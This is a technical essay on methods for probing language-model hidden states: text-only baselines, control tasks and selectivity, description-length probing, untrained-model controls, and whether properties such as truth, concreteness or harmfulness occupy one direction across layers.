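Researchers can check for word-level shortcuts by training a second classifier only on counts of words or short word sequences in the text. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for probes that detect malicious prompts. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, last-layer probes were more than 98% accurate, but a naive Bayes classifier on word counts was usually above 95%. Accuracy also varied little with depth. In three models, a first-layer probe was 94–98% accurate and a middle-layer probe was more than 99% accurate.

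A text-only classifier that does well shows that a shortcut exists, but testing whether the probe uses it requires texts for which the shortcut would give the wrong label. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the figure rose to 83–100%, so the probes had relied heavily on the way malicious prompts are phrased. They also relied on individual words, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

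Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harmfulness, because the models classified at least 96% of prompts correctly when asked directly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the prompts were the original ones, and word counts are enough to classify most of those correctly. Asking the models about the bread questions would have been a better test.

In another study with misleading cues, the probes held up better. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for whether a request requires outside information, further processing, or an action that changes something. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right. On ordinary requests the probes scored 92–95%, and the text-only classifiers 83–86%. The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks how many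 cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, which sounds like it needs a live inventory search, but the request itself contains the number. On these the probes fell to 58–62% and the text-only classifiers to 36–39%. The probes' lead grew from at most 12 points to at least 19, so the hidden states clearly contain something beyond the cues the text-only classifiers used. But the probes also lost more than 30 points, so a good part of their original accuracy came from cues like these.

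Within the same study, hidden states can predict some labels better than word counts do, but not others. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to classify the steps in a model's written reasoning. Hidden states did better than word counts overall, but word counts did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts. Models introduce these steps with stock phrases.

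### More dimensions than examples

Counting equations shows why a probe with more dimensions than training texts can fit even random labels. With 2,048-dimensional hidden states, the probe has 2,048 weights and one offset. Suppose there are 500 training texts. Requiring a score of exactly +1 or −1 for each text gives 500 linear equations in 2,049 unknowns:

$$w \cdot h_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 500$$

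These equations have a solution for every choice of labels $y_i$, except in special cases such as two texts with different labels but the same hidden state. Even with 4,098 texts, twice the number of unknowns, a linear rule can separate the classes for half of all possible labellings, by a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965.

Perfect separation of the training set is common. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested for it on six datasets at each of 28 layers and found it in 152 of the 168 cases. Perfect separation therefore can't distinguish one layer from another.

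Scoring on held-out texts solves this problem, but a low score at some layer may only mean that the probe needed more training examples. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which used 5,376-dimensional hidden states, one probe's held-out score rose from 0.39 to 0.62 and then 0.75 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and 852. It reached 0.89 with still more data.

Training probes on shuffled labels tests the fitting and scoring procedure. If these probes score above chance on average, the procedure has a flaw, such as the same texts appearing in both the training and test sets. But a probe trained on a single shuffle can score far from chance. Leung reports that for plain sentiment, the gap between the real and the shuffled probe peaked at 0.73. The real probe can't score above 1, so the shuffled one scored at most 0.27. Researchers shuffled the labels of harmful and harmless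 prompts 20 times for the open model Olmo 3 7B. The average AUROC was 0.51, but scores varied widely between shuffles in later stages of training.

This happens because shuffling rarely balances the classes exactly. Suppose slightly more of the positive texts are labelled "negative". If positive and negative texts form two tight clusters, the probe learns this imbalance and labels nearly every test text the wrong way round. Researchers can account for this by shuffling many times and comparing the real score with the whole range of results.

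Shuffling the labels can't detect shortcuts, because it breaks their link to the words as well as to the property. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore also uses a text-only classifier and a control that reduces each hidden state to 64 random projections. The second control shows how much of the score remains when the probe has far fewer weights.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed shuffling labels by word instead of by text. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 with recurrent layers, and probed it for parts of speech such as noun or verb, using 45 tags. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity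 is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but much better at memorising random ones, which is a good argument for using linear probes.

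The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier researchers had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest instead that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify from it, and knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its part of speech.

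Transformers have a similar gradient. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe identifies the input token most easily in the earliest layers. This becomes harder in the middle layers, somewhat easier later, and harder again at the end. Probe accuracy across layers may partly follow the same pattern for any property that correlates with particular words.

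The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states really encode the property. But high selectivity doesn't show that the layer itself added the property, since the plain-sentiment probe clearly beat its shuffled-label control even at layers that had added nothing.

Low selectivity is ambiguous too. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's inflection (such as past tense or plural) and its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Selectivity for inflection was 0.4 to 0.6 throughout. For the dictionary form, probes on early layers were 80–100% accurate, but selectivity was close to zero at every depth. Li and Subramani take this as evidence of surface correlations. However, to find the dictionary form, a probe mostly needs to recognise the word, as it does in the control task, so selectivity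 would be low however clearly a layer represented the dictionary form.

Researchers have also criticised the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, which makes the control unnaturally easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. Its method scored 74% on such tags, and hidden states contain the word's identity, which is most of the information the task requires.

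A more recent design tailors the control to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Hidden states from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the hidden states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserves any advantage from knowing the position but removes any other link between the hidden states and the labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B. The same method works for text length or source if the labels are shuffled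 only among texts that share it.

### How much a probe has to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length of this online code is

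$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. The code is short if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples. A probe that has to memorise each word pays for all the words it hasn't met yet.

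Voita and Titov used minimum description length probing, with a probe that had two hidden layers, to predict parts of speech and Hewitt and Liang's random tags from ELMo's representations. Encoding the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
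| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Probe accuracy at layer 0 is higher for random tags than for real ones, which would absurdly imply that the layer represents random tags better. Code length ranks the two correctly. It also ranks layers more reliably. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but their code lengths were clearly different across seeds.

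Description length doesn't protect against easy shortcuts. If one word or a difference in format reveals the label, the probe learns the shortcut from a handful of examples, so the description length is very short.

### Length, format and source

An accuracy curve that rises with depth can be just as misleading as one that is flat from layer 0. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for whether a question called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation), using 250 questions of each type. Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32 of 40, as one would expect if the model worked out the type of reasoning along the way. But each type of question came from a different dataset, so a probe trained to identify the dataset would have exactly the same labels.

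The low start is no reassurance, because the researchers used only the last token of the prompt, and every prompt ended with the same template. At layer 0 the hidden states were therefore identical, and no probe could have beaten chance, however obvious the differences earlier in the prompt. With last-token probes, a text-only classifier is a better baseline than layer 0. Here even the number of answer options would be enough to get two thirds of the questions right, since only the abductive ones had two options instead of four. (Sahoo and colleagues report 33% for a classifier that used only this number, which looks like an error.)

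To show that format explained the result, they fitted a regression that predicts the hidden states from dataset, number of options and response length, and subtracted its predictions. Probe accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that the separation is entirely due to format, but this doesn't follow, because dataset and reasoning type are the same variable here. The subtraction therefore also removes the average difference between reasoning types, which would push a linear probe's accuracy towards chance even if the model represented the types perfectly. They acknowledge that the method may remove real signal. Distinguishing the two explanations would require different data.

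Part of the dataset from Choo and colleagues consists of 210 families of requests, each with one request of every type about the same scenario, so the topic can't predict the type. They also kept each family on one side of the train-test split. When researchers can't match texts this way, they can score the probe separately within narrow ranges of length or position. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* scored its probe separately on five segments of Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.97, so position alone doesn't explain its results.

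### Harmfulness in an untrained model

The most direct way to find out what training contributed is to run the same analysis on a model with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe for the sentiment of film reviews scored above chance on the hidden states of a randomly initialised BERT. Random weights still give each word its own vector, and random layers mix these vectors without erasing them, so a probe can learn which words are favourable.

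An untrained layer can even make a property easier for a probe to extract than it was from the layer's input. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random ones. On a second part-of-speech dataset, the code length was 462 kilobits at layer 0, 294 after a random layer and 192 after a trained one. Mixing in the neighbouring words with random weights therefore accounted for more than half of the trained layer's improvement over layer 0.

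The Olmo researchers used the same logic to ask when a model learns about harmfulness. They took 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random initialisation to the finished chat model, and computed difference-in-means directions at layer 15 between harmless prompts and seven categories of harmful ones, including financial crime and hate speech. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, AUROC was about 0.9 or more at the earliest checkpoints and stayed near the maximum for the rest of training. Because a randomly initialised network has not been trained on any text, its high AUROC can't be evidence that it has learned about harmfulness.

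They then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with the same meaning but different vocabulary. AUROC early in training dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose unevenly as training went on. They also used Wang and colleagues' prompts, in which harmful requests and their harmless versions share the same structure. The untrained model scored about 0.5 to 0.7 on these, and AUROC rose more steadily during training. Rephrasing the harmless versions made the classes differ in style again, and some early scores went back up. The point in training at which harmfulness seems to emerge therefore depends heavily on the test set.

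Early scores aren't always high. A direction for truthfulness was tested on true and false statements about cities. It scored much lower in early layers and improved gradually with depth, probably because the true and false statements use much the same words.

Selectivity can also show learning that accuracy does not. Li and Subramani found that in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, probe accuracy for inflection was high at the first checkpoints they tested and barely improved, while selectivity rose quickly over the first few checkpoints.

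Claims that a property emerges over training or over depth are safest when tested on texts where an untrained model and a text-only classifier both score close to chance. Without such texts, researchers can at least report the untrained model's score at the same layer. If it is 0.90 and the trained model scores 0.97, training accounts for the 0.07 difference.

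## Testing whether one direction is enough

The claim that late layers compress a property into one direction needs a testable definition. A property is compressed at a layer if one direction passes two tests. In the prediction test, the projection onto that direction should predict the property as well as the full hidden state does. In the removal test, a researcher deletes the direction from every hidden state and trains a new probe, which should predict the property no better than chance. Late compression means that properties come closer to passing both tests in the last layers than in the middle ones.

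For a property with two values, each test is too easy on its own, but it is harder for the same direction to pass both. A linear probe is a single projection plus a constant, so the direction of its weights always passes the prediction test when compared with that probe. The difference-in-means direction always passes the removal test if the new probe is linear, by a theorem discussed below.

### One projection against a full probe

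To run the prediction test, the researcher computes a direction from training texts, usually the difference in means, and projects the hidden states of held-out texts onto it. If one direction is enough, these projections should predict the property as well as a probe trained on the full hidden states of the same training texts.

Correlated noise can make the result misleading. Suppose a layer has two-dimensional hidden states. The class means differ by $\delta = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates follow bell curves with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix within each class, Fisher's formula gives the best direction and its d′:

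$$w^* \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta \propto (1, -0.9), \qquad d'^2 = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 5.26$$

| | Difference in means, (1, 0) | Best direction, (1, −0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d′ along the direction | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| Accuracy from the projection alone | 69% | 87% |
| Accuracy of a new linear probe after deleting the direction | 50% | 60% |

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it can't tell them apart by itself. But it is a good estimate of the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cancels most of that noise and reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19.

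One direction is enough for prediction here. Both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, so no rule, linear or not, can beat the 87% accuracy of the best single direction. That direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.74 with the difference in means, which reaches 69%. A researcher who compared that 69% with a full probe's 87% might wrongly conclude that the property takes up several dimensions. The two directions coincide only if noise along the difference in means is uncorrelated with noise in every perpendicular direction.

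*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested 14 small models, comparing a full linear probe for truth with a single axis, the dominant direction of the differences between true and false versions of the same statement. On 250 pairs of statements, the probe's AUROC was 0.007 to 0.150 higher than the axis's, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis scored 0.94 and the probe 0.99 on common facts such as capitals. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the axis scored 0.64 and the probe 0.84.

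This gap shows that the axis is not the best direction, possibly because of correlated noise. Vicidomini treats it as a measure of dimensionality and argues that truth spreads over more directions when the model lacks knowledge of the facts, but the full probe is linear, so it also uses one direction. The link with knowledge is doubtful too. Vicidomini says the gap shrinks within each model family as factual knowledge increases, but in both the Gemma and Granite pairs, the model that reproduced more facts had the larger gap.

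The gap also depends on the last token. Vicidomini's sentences end with a full stop, so the hidden states come from the same token in every sentence. When the full stop was removed, the last token was the word that makes the statement true or false, and the average gap in six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016.

A low score along one direction is evidence that a property needs more directions only if a richer probe does better. Ermellino and colleagues, for example, found weak separation of implicit toxicity using a full linear probe, so only a nonlinear probe could have shown that one direction was too few.

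### Deleting a direction and refitting

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned the removal test into a routine called iterative nullspace projection. The researcher trains a linear probe, ablates the direction of its weights, and repeats both steps on the resulting hidden states. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), the routine stops when new probes consistently do no better than always guessing the most common class. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the routine as a way to test whether a model uses a property such as grammatical number.

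The number of passes can exceed the number of directions that the property occupies, as it does in the correlated-noise example. The first probe finds (1, −0.9) and is 87% accurate. After the routine deletes that direction, the hidden states lie along the line through (0.9, 1), where the class means still differ a little, so the next probe is 60% accurate. The routine would then delete that direction too, leaving nothing of the hidden state, even though one direction was enough for the best possible prediction. Each pass also lowers the rank of the hidden states, and *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) warns that erasing many properties this way could damage the hidden states beyond use.

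*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a way to erase a property in one step. The method relies on a theorem that if every class has the same average hidden state, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any loss that is convex in the predictor's score, such as the loss in logistic regression. To prove it, note that a linear predictor's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average hidden state. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each text's score with its class's average score can't raise the expected loss. If the class averages are all equal, this replacement gives every text the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor.

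To erase a two-way property from linear probes, it is therefore enough to make two averages equal. Deleting the difference-in-means direction does this, which is why the table shows 50% for it. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible in mean squared distance. For two classes, its formula reduces to

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w^* \cdot (h - \mu)}{w^* \cdot \delta}\,\delta$$

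where $\mu$ is the average over all texts. LEACE measures the property with the best probe's weights and subtracts along the difference in means, so it uses both of the vectors that Yao and colleagues distinguished. In the example, measuring from the overall average, it replaces the first coordinate with 0.9 times the second. If the classes are equally common, the mean squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for setting the first coordinate to zero.

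Erasing a single direction can stop linear probes from detecting any two-way property at any layer, so passing the removal test isn't evidence that the property was compressed into one direction. Researchers can learn more by training a nonlinear probe after the erasure, since the classes may still differ in spread or shape. They can also test subsets of the texts separately, because the class averages can be equal over all texts but differ within a subset.

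Any deletion method has to be tested with a newly trained probe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) estimated subspaces that represent which language a text is in and deleted them. Deleting ten dimensions at selected layers reduced the accuracy of the original probe, trained before the deletion, to 24–36% in three of four models. But a retrained probe stayed above 99.7% at every depth, rank and strength tested. Deleting directions found without language labels also substantially reduced the original probe's accuracy in those three models, so its failure wasn't specific to language. The retrained probe's success also implies that the deletion hadn't made the languages' average hidden states equal on these texts, because equal averages would have made a probe trained in the usual way fail.

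A model can also store the same information several times, so the number of directions that are enough to perform a task can differ from the number that must be removed to prevent it. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, calls a subspace sufficient if the model still performs its task when only that part of the hidden state remains, and necessary if performance falls to near chance without it. In small transformers learning to add numbers modulo 53, the number of sufficient dimensions stayed stable as training continued with weight decay, which penalises large weights. But the number that had to be removed before performance collapsed grew several times over, because the models were spreading the same computation across more and more equivalent copies.

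Schiffman also provides some of the best evidence for a one-dimensional property in language models. In six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one direction controlled whether the verb agreed with a singular or plural subject. Deleting it made agreement worse, and reversing it made the models prefer the wrong verb form. The same models needed several dimensions for another task, working out which of two people named in a sentence receives something.

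### Why the largest component is a poor guide

Some studies look for a dominant direction in a set of paired differences instead of training a probe. For truth, a pair might be "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The researcher subtracts one hidden state from the other for every pair, stacks the differences as rows of a matrix $D$, and computes its singular value decomposition:

$$D = U S V^\top$$

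The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences' total squared length each accounts for. If the first accounts for nearly all of it, the differences mostly lie along one line. Swapping the two statements in a pair only flips the sign of a row, which leaves the directions unchanged. The method therefore requires the statements to be paired, but doesn't require labels for which statement in each pair is true.

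A dominant first component shows that the differences have something in common, but not that it is the property of interest. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts that differed in one of six properties related to a model's view of its own situation. The first principal component explained 68–97% of the variance in the average differences. The paper attributes this to a shared signal that someone had modified the prompt. Probes for the six properties themselves pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with an average absolute cosine below 0.06. (Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this is only weak evidence that the properties are independent.)

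Truth provides an even clearer example once the data include negated statements. Let $t_A$ be the average difference between true and false affirmative statements, and $t_N$ the same for negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, described truth with two directions built from these:

$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A + t_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A - t_N)$$

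The general direction $t_G$ is the part that affirmative and negated statements share. The polarity direction $t_P$ is the part that reverses: going from false to true moves an affirmative statement by $t_G + t_P$ and a negated one by $t_G - t_P$. In a balanced mixture of both kinds, and leaving noise aside, the first component of the paired differences lies along whichever of the two is longer, if they are perpendicular. Multiplying out gives

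$$t_A \cdot t_N = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

so the polarity direction is longer whenever $t_A$ and $t_N$ point in broadly opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found a cosine of −0.42 between them. The first component duly had a cosine of 0.96 with the polarity direction and only 0.16 with the general one. Anyone who took the largest component for a truth direction would have sorted affirmative and negated statements in opposite ways.

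Principal components of the hidden states themselves are an even worse guide, because they are calculated without reference to the property. In the earlier comparison of two hypothetical layers, layer A had a within-class variance of 25 on an axis where the class means were equal. That axis would be the first principal component, explaining 99% of the variance but containing no information about the class.

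Real transformers show a milder version of this. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares transformers with state-space models, which process text without attention. A single component dominates the variance in the transformers, while the variance in the state-space models is spread much more evenly. But deleting the largest components reduced the accuracy of probes for facts, such as a person's occupation, by similar amounts in both. This suggests that the transformers' dominant component is not the main axis for facts, because deleting it should otherwise have reduced accuracy more in the transformers.

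### A perfect score leaves the direction open

Even when projecting onto one direction works as well as a full probe, the data may not uniquely determine that direction. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length, and recorded the last token's hidden state at each of the model's 28 layers. The difference-in-means direction worked best at layer 18, with an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75%. A logistic-regression probe on all 1,024 dimensions had the same scores at layer 12, its best layer.

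Nabi also reports that projecting onto the probe's own weights matched the full probe, as it necessarily would. The difference-in-means result is a real finding, but it was easy to get on this dataset, where a classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.99 and an accuracy of 96%. Because word frequencies leave so little to explain, the comparison can't show whether one direction captures more in some layers than in others.

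The two methods found directions that differed more than you would expect from the AUROC, which was at or near 1 throughout. The cosine similarity between the directions was about 0.99 at layer 1, fell to about 0.73 near layer 15 (elsewhere the paper gives a minimum above 0.75), then rose to between 0.85 and 0.89 in the late layers.

If two classes are far apart, many directions separate them almost perfectly. Suppose each class is a cloud with the same spread in every direction, and d′ along the difference in means is 10. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.73 to that difference, d′ is 7.3, and the AUROC is only about one part in ten million below 1. Even a direction with a cosine of 0.33 would have an AUROC of 0.99. Logistic regression returns just one of these directions, and which one depends on the training method and the few texts closest to the boundary. The lower agreement in the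 middle layers is therefore compatible with a one-dimensional property, but also with correlated noise or several redundant directions, and AUROC can't distinguish these explanations.

Nabi's main question was whether a direction found before further training remains valid afterwards. After the model was trained on school maths problems with reinforcement learning, its difference-in-means directions had an average cosine of only 0.45 with the original ones at the same layers. The new directions still had an AUROC of 1.00. The difference in means depends only on the class averages, so the change can't have come from fitting a probe that had many equally good solutions. Either the averages moved relative to each other or the whole space rotated. Either way, anyone monitoring the model with the old direction would have had to check it again.

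### Properties that need more than one direction

A single projection can still predict truth under the two-dimensional account. A direction that is perpendicular to $t_P$ and has a positive projection on $t_G$ gives true statements higher scores than false ones, whether the statements are affirmative or negated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.95 on negated statements.

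The extra dimension matters when a direction is deleted. After deleting $t_G$ from a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, true and false statements have the same average, and no linear probe can separate them. But truth is still readable along $t_P$ within each half of the mixture, so it would pass the removal test on the full mixture but fail it on the affirmative or negated statements alone.

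The evidence that refusal takes up more than one dimension comes from interventions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found sets of perpendicular directions that all control whether a model refuses a request. Any combination of them with non-negative weights has the same effect, so together they form a cone, whereas a one-dimensional property would have only a single ray. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applied this idea to factual statements and found further directions, nearly perpendicular to the difference in means, that also reliably changed a model's true-or-false judgements.

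These results show that the model's output responds to several directions, but the property may not vary along all of them in ordinary text, because later layers could convert changes along different directions into the same output. The paper on truth suggests that its additional directions may correspond to related properties, such as certainty.

Days of the week need two dimensions for a different reason: their order wraps around. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found them arranged around a circle in the hidden states of language models. If the circle has a radius of 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart. When the circle is projected onto a line, the closest pair is only 0.19 apart even at the best angle, and the order becomes something like Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Moving two days ahead is the same rotation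 in the plane whatever the starting day, but no single shift along the line works for every day. Engels and colleagues' interventions suggest that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle when working out which day comes two days after Monday.

If a property has $n$ values, its class averages, measured from their common centre, span at most $n-1$ dimensions. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) builds this number into its definition, so a property with two values gets one dimension by assumption. Seven weekdays arranged in a circle span only two of the six available dimensions.

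*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) examined an intermediate case, the small model of the board game Othello. Each of the board's 64 squares is empty, holds the current player's stone, or holds the opponent's, so ordinary linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. The paper replaced these with a vector for each square, a vector for each state, and a rule for combining them. This structure matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters, provided that the state vectors had at least two dimensions. One dimension separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the two players. The original 192 directions could be computed almost exactly from the new structure. A property can therefore look like a single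 direction because the researcher asked a yes-or-no question about part of a larger structure.

### Counting directions layer by layer

To test late compression, we would want to know how many directions a property needs at every layer, but very few studies report this. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, come closest. For each number of dimensions $d$ at several layers, they trained a projection to $d$ dimensions together with a small nonlinear probe. They recorded the smallest $d$ whose accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the best for that layer. The table gives their results for BERT-base, which has 12 layers.

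| BERT layer | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech: best accuracy | 81% | 84% | 88% | 88% | 85% |
| Part of speech: dimensions needed | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Type of grammatical link between two words: dimensions needed | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Whether one word depends on another: dimensions needed | 13 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 20 |

None of these properties fits in fewer dimensions towards the last layer. Part of speech needs ten dimensions at the last layer and seven at layer 8, even though the last layer's accuracy is lower. This is clear evidence against late compression as a general rule, but it only covers grammar in an older model that fills in missing words. A model that predicts the next token might treat sentiment or harmfulness differently. The method is also less informative for properties with only two values, which may need just one dimension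 at every layer.

Several newer studies address the question less directly. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes with a limited number of dimensions at every layer, but did so to compare transformers with state-space models, which needed a similar number of dimensions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) found a low-dimensional subspace for relations such as country and capital at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. That layer was chosen based on interventions, and a dimension count at one layer can't show a trend across depth. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers. This is evidence against compression of the hidden states overall, but a single property could still come to occupy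 fewer dimensions even as the hidden states as a whole occupy more.

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, make the most explicit claim of late compression. They conclude that the later layers compress concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something physical, into one direction. They gave four models pairs of sentences that used the same noun literally and figuratively, such as a broken window and a window of opportunity. Nonlinear probes distinguished the two uses from as early as layer 2. They then computed the difference in means between concrete and abstract nouns at every layer, stacked these vectors, and took the first component as a single axis for the whole network. Projections onto this axis separated the two uses with an AUROC of around 0.90 from the middle layers to the last, and less well in earlier layers.

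A simpler explanation for the low early scores is that concreteness may lie along one direction in the early layers too, but a different one. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so if the researchers stacked the differences without rescaling them, the late layers had the most influence on the shared axis. A fair comparison would fit a separate direction at each layer and compare it with a full probe at the same layer.

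Ghosh and Jiang also tested subspaces with two, three and four dimensions and got lower AUROC in the middle and later layers, which they take as further evidence that concreteness is one-dimensional. But they averaged the projections onto the $k$ directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ to get a single score, and

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i \cdot h = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\right) \cdot h$$

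Each of these tests therefore still used one direction, but a worse one. A probe that weighted the $k$ projections separately could give the useless ones a weight near zero, so adding more projections would reduce its performance little or not at all.

Their single axis transfers well. Built from Wikipedia sentences and applied at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, it detected idioms and metaphors in four datasets with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96. Nonlinear classifiers trained on each dataset, using the full hidden state of the last layer, scored 0.95 to 0.99. The gap was larger on one of two datasets of metonymy (such as "the city" for its people), where the axis scored 0.86 and the classifier 0.96. One direction clearly contains much of the relevant information, but the two methods used different layers and training data, so comparing them can't show that the information became more concentrated with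 depth.

Truth provides better evidence of a move from two directions towards one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along the general direction $t_G$ and the polarity direction $t_P$ at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the polarity direction was fading. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a transitional stage. Consistent with this, their probes trained on affirmative statements about cities misclassified almost all negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but classified them correctly in the middle layers.

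This is a form of compression, but it happens by the middle of the network instead of near the end. It is also incomplete at the layers with published figures. The two directions together account for only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two thirds at layer 12, so the rest must lie along other directions.

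## Where in depth different properties become separable

At layer 0, the last token's vector depends only on that token, so it can't show whether the whole text is favourable or true. Attention first has to collect the relevant words. If no single word determines the answer, a nonlinear step has to combine them, and attention may then have to carry the result to the token where the researcher reads it. Properties that need more of these steps should become separable deeper in the network, but the published results vary far more than this predicts. One study detected the intellectual demands of a question at layer 2 of 36, and another found that idioms were easiest to detect at layer 0 and harder in later layers.

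### How attention gathers a property of the text

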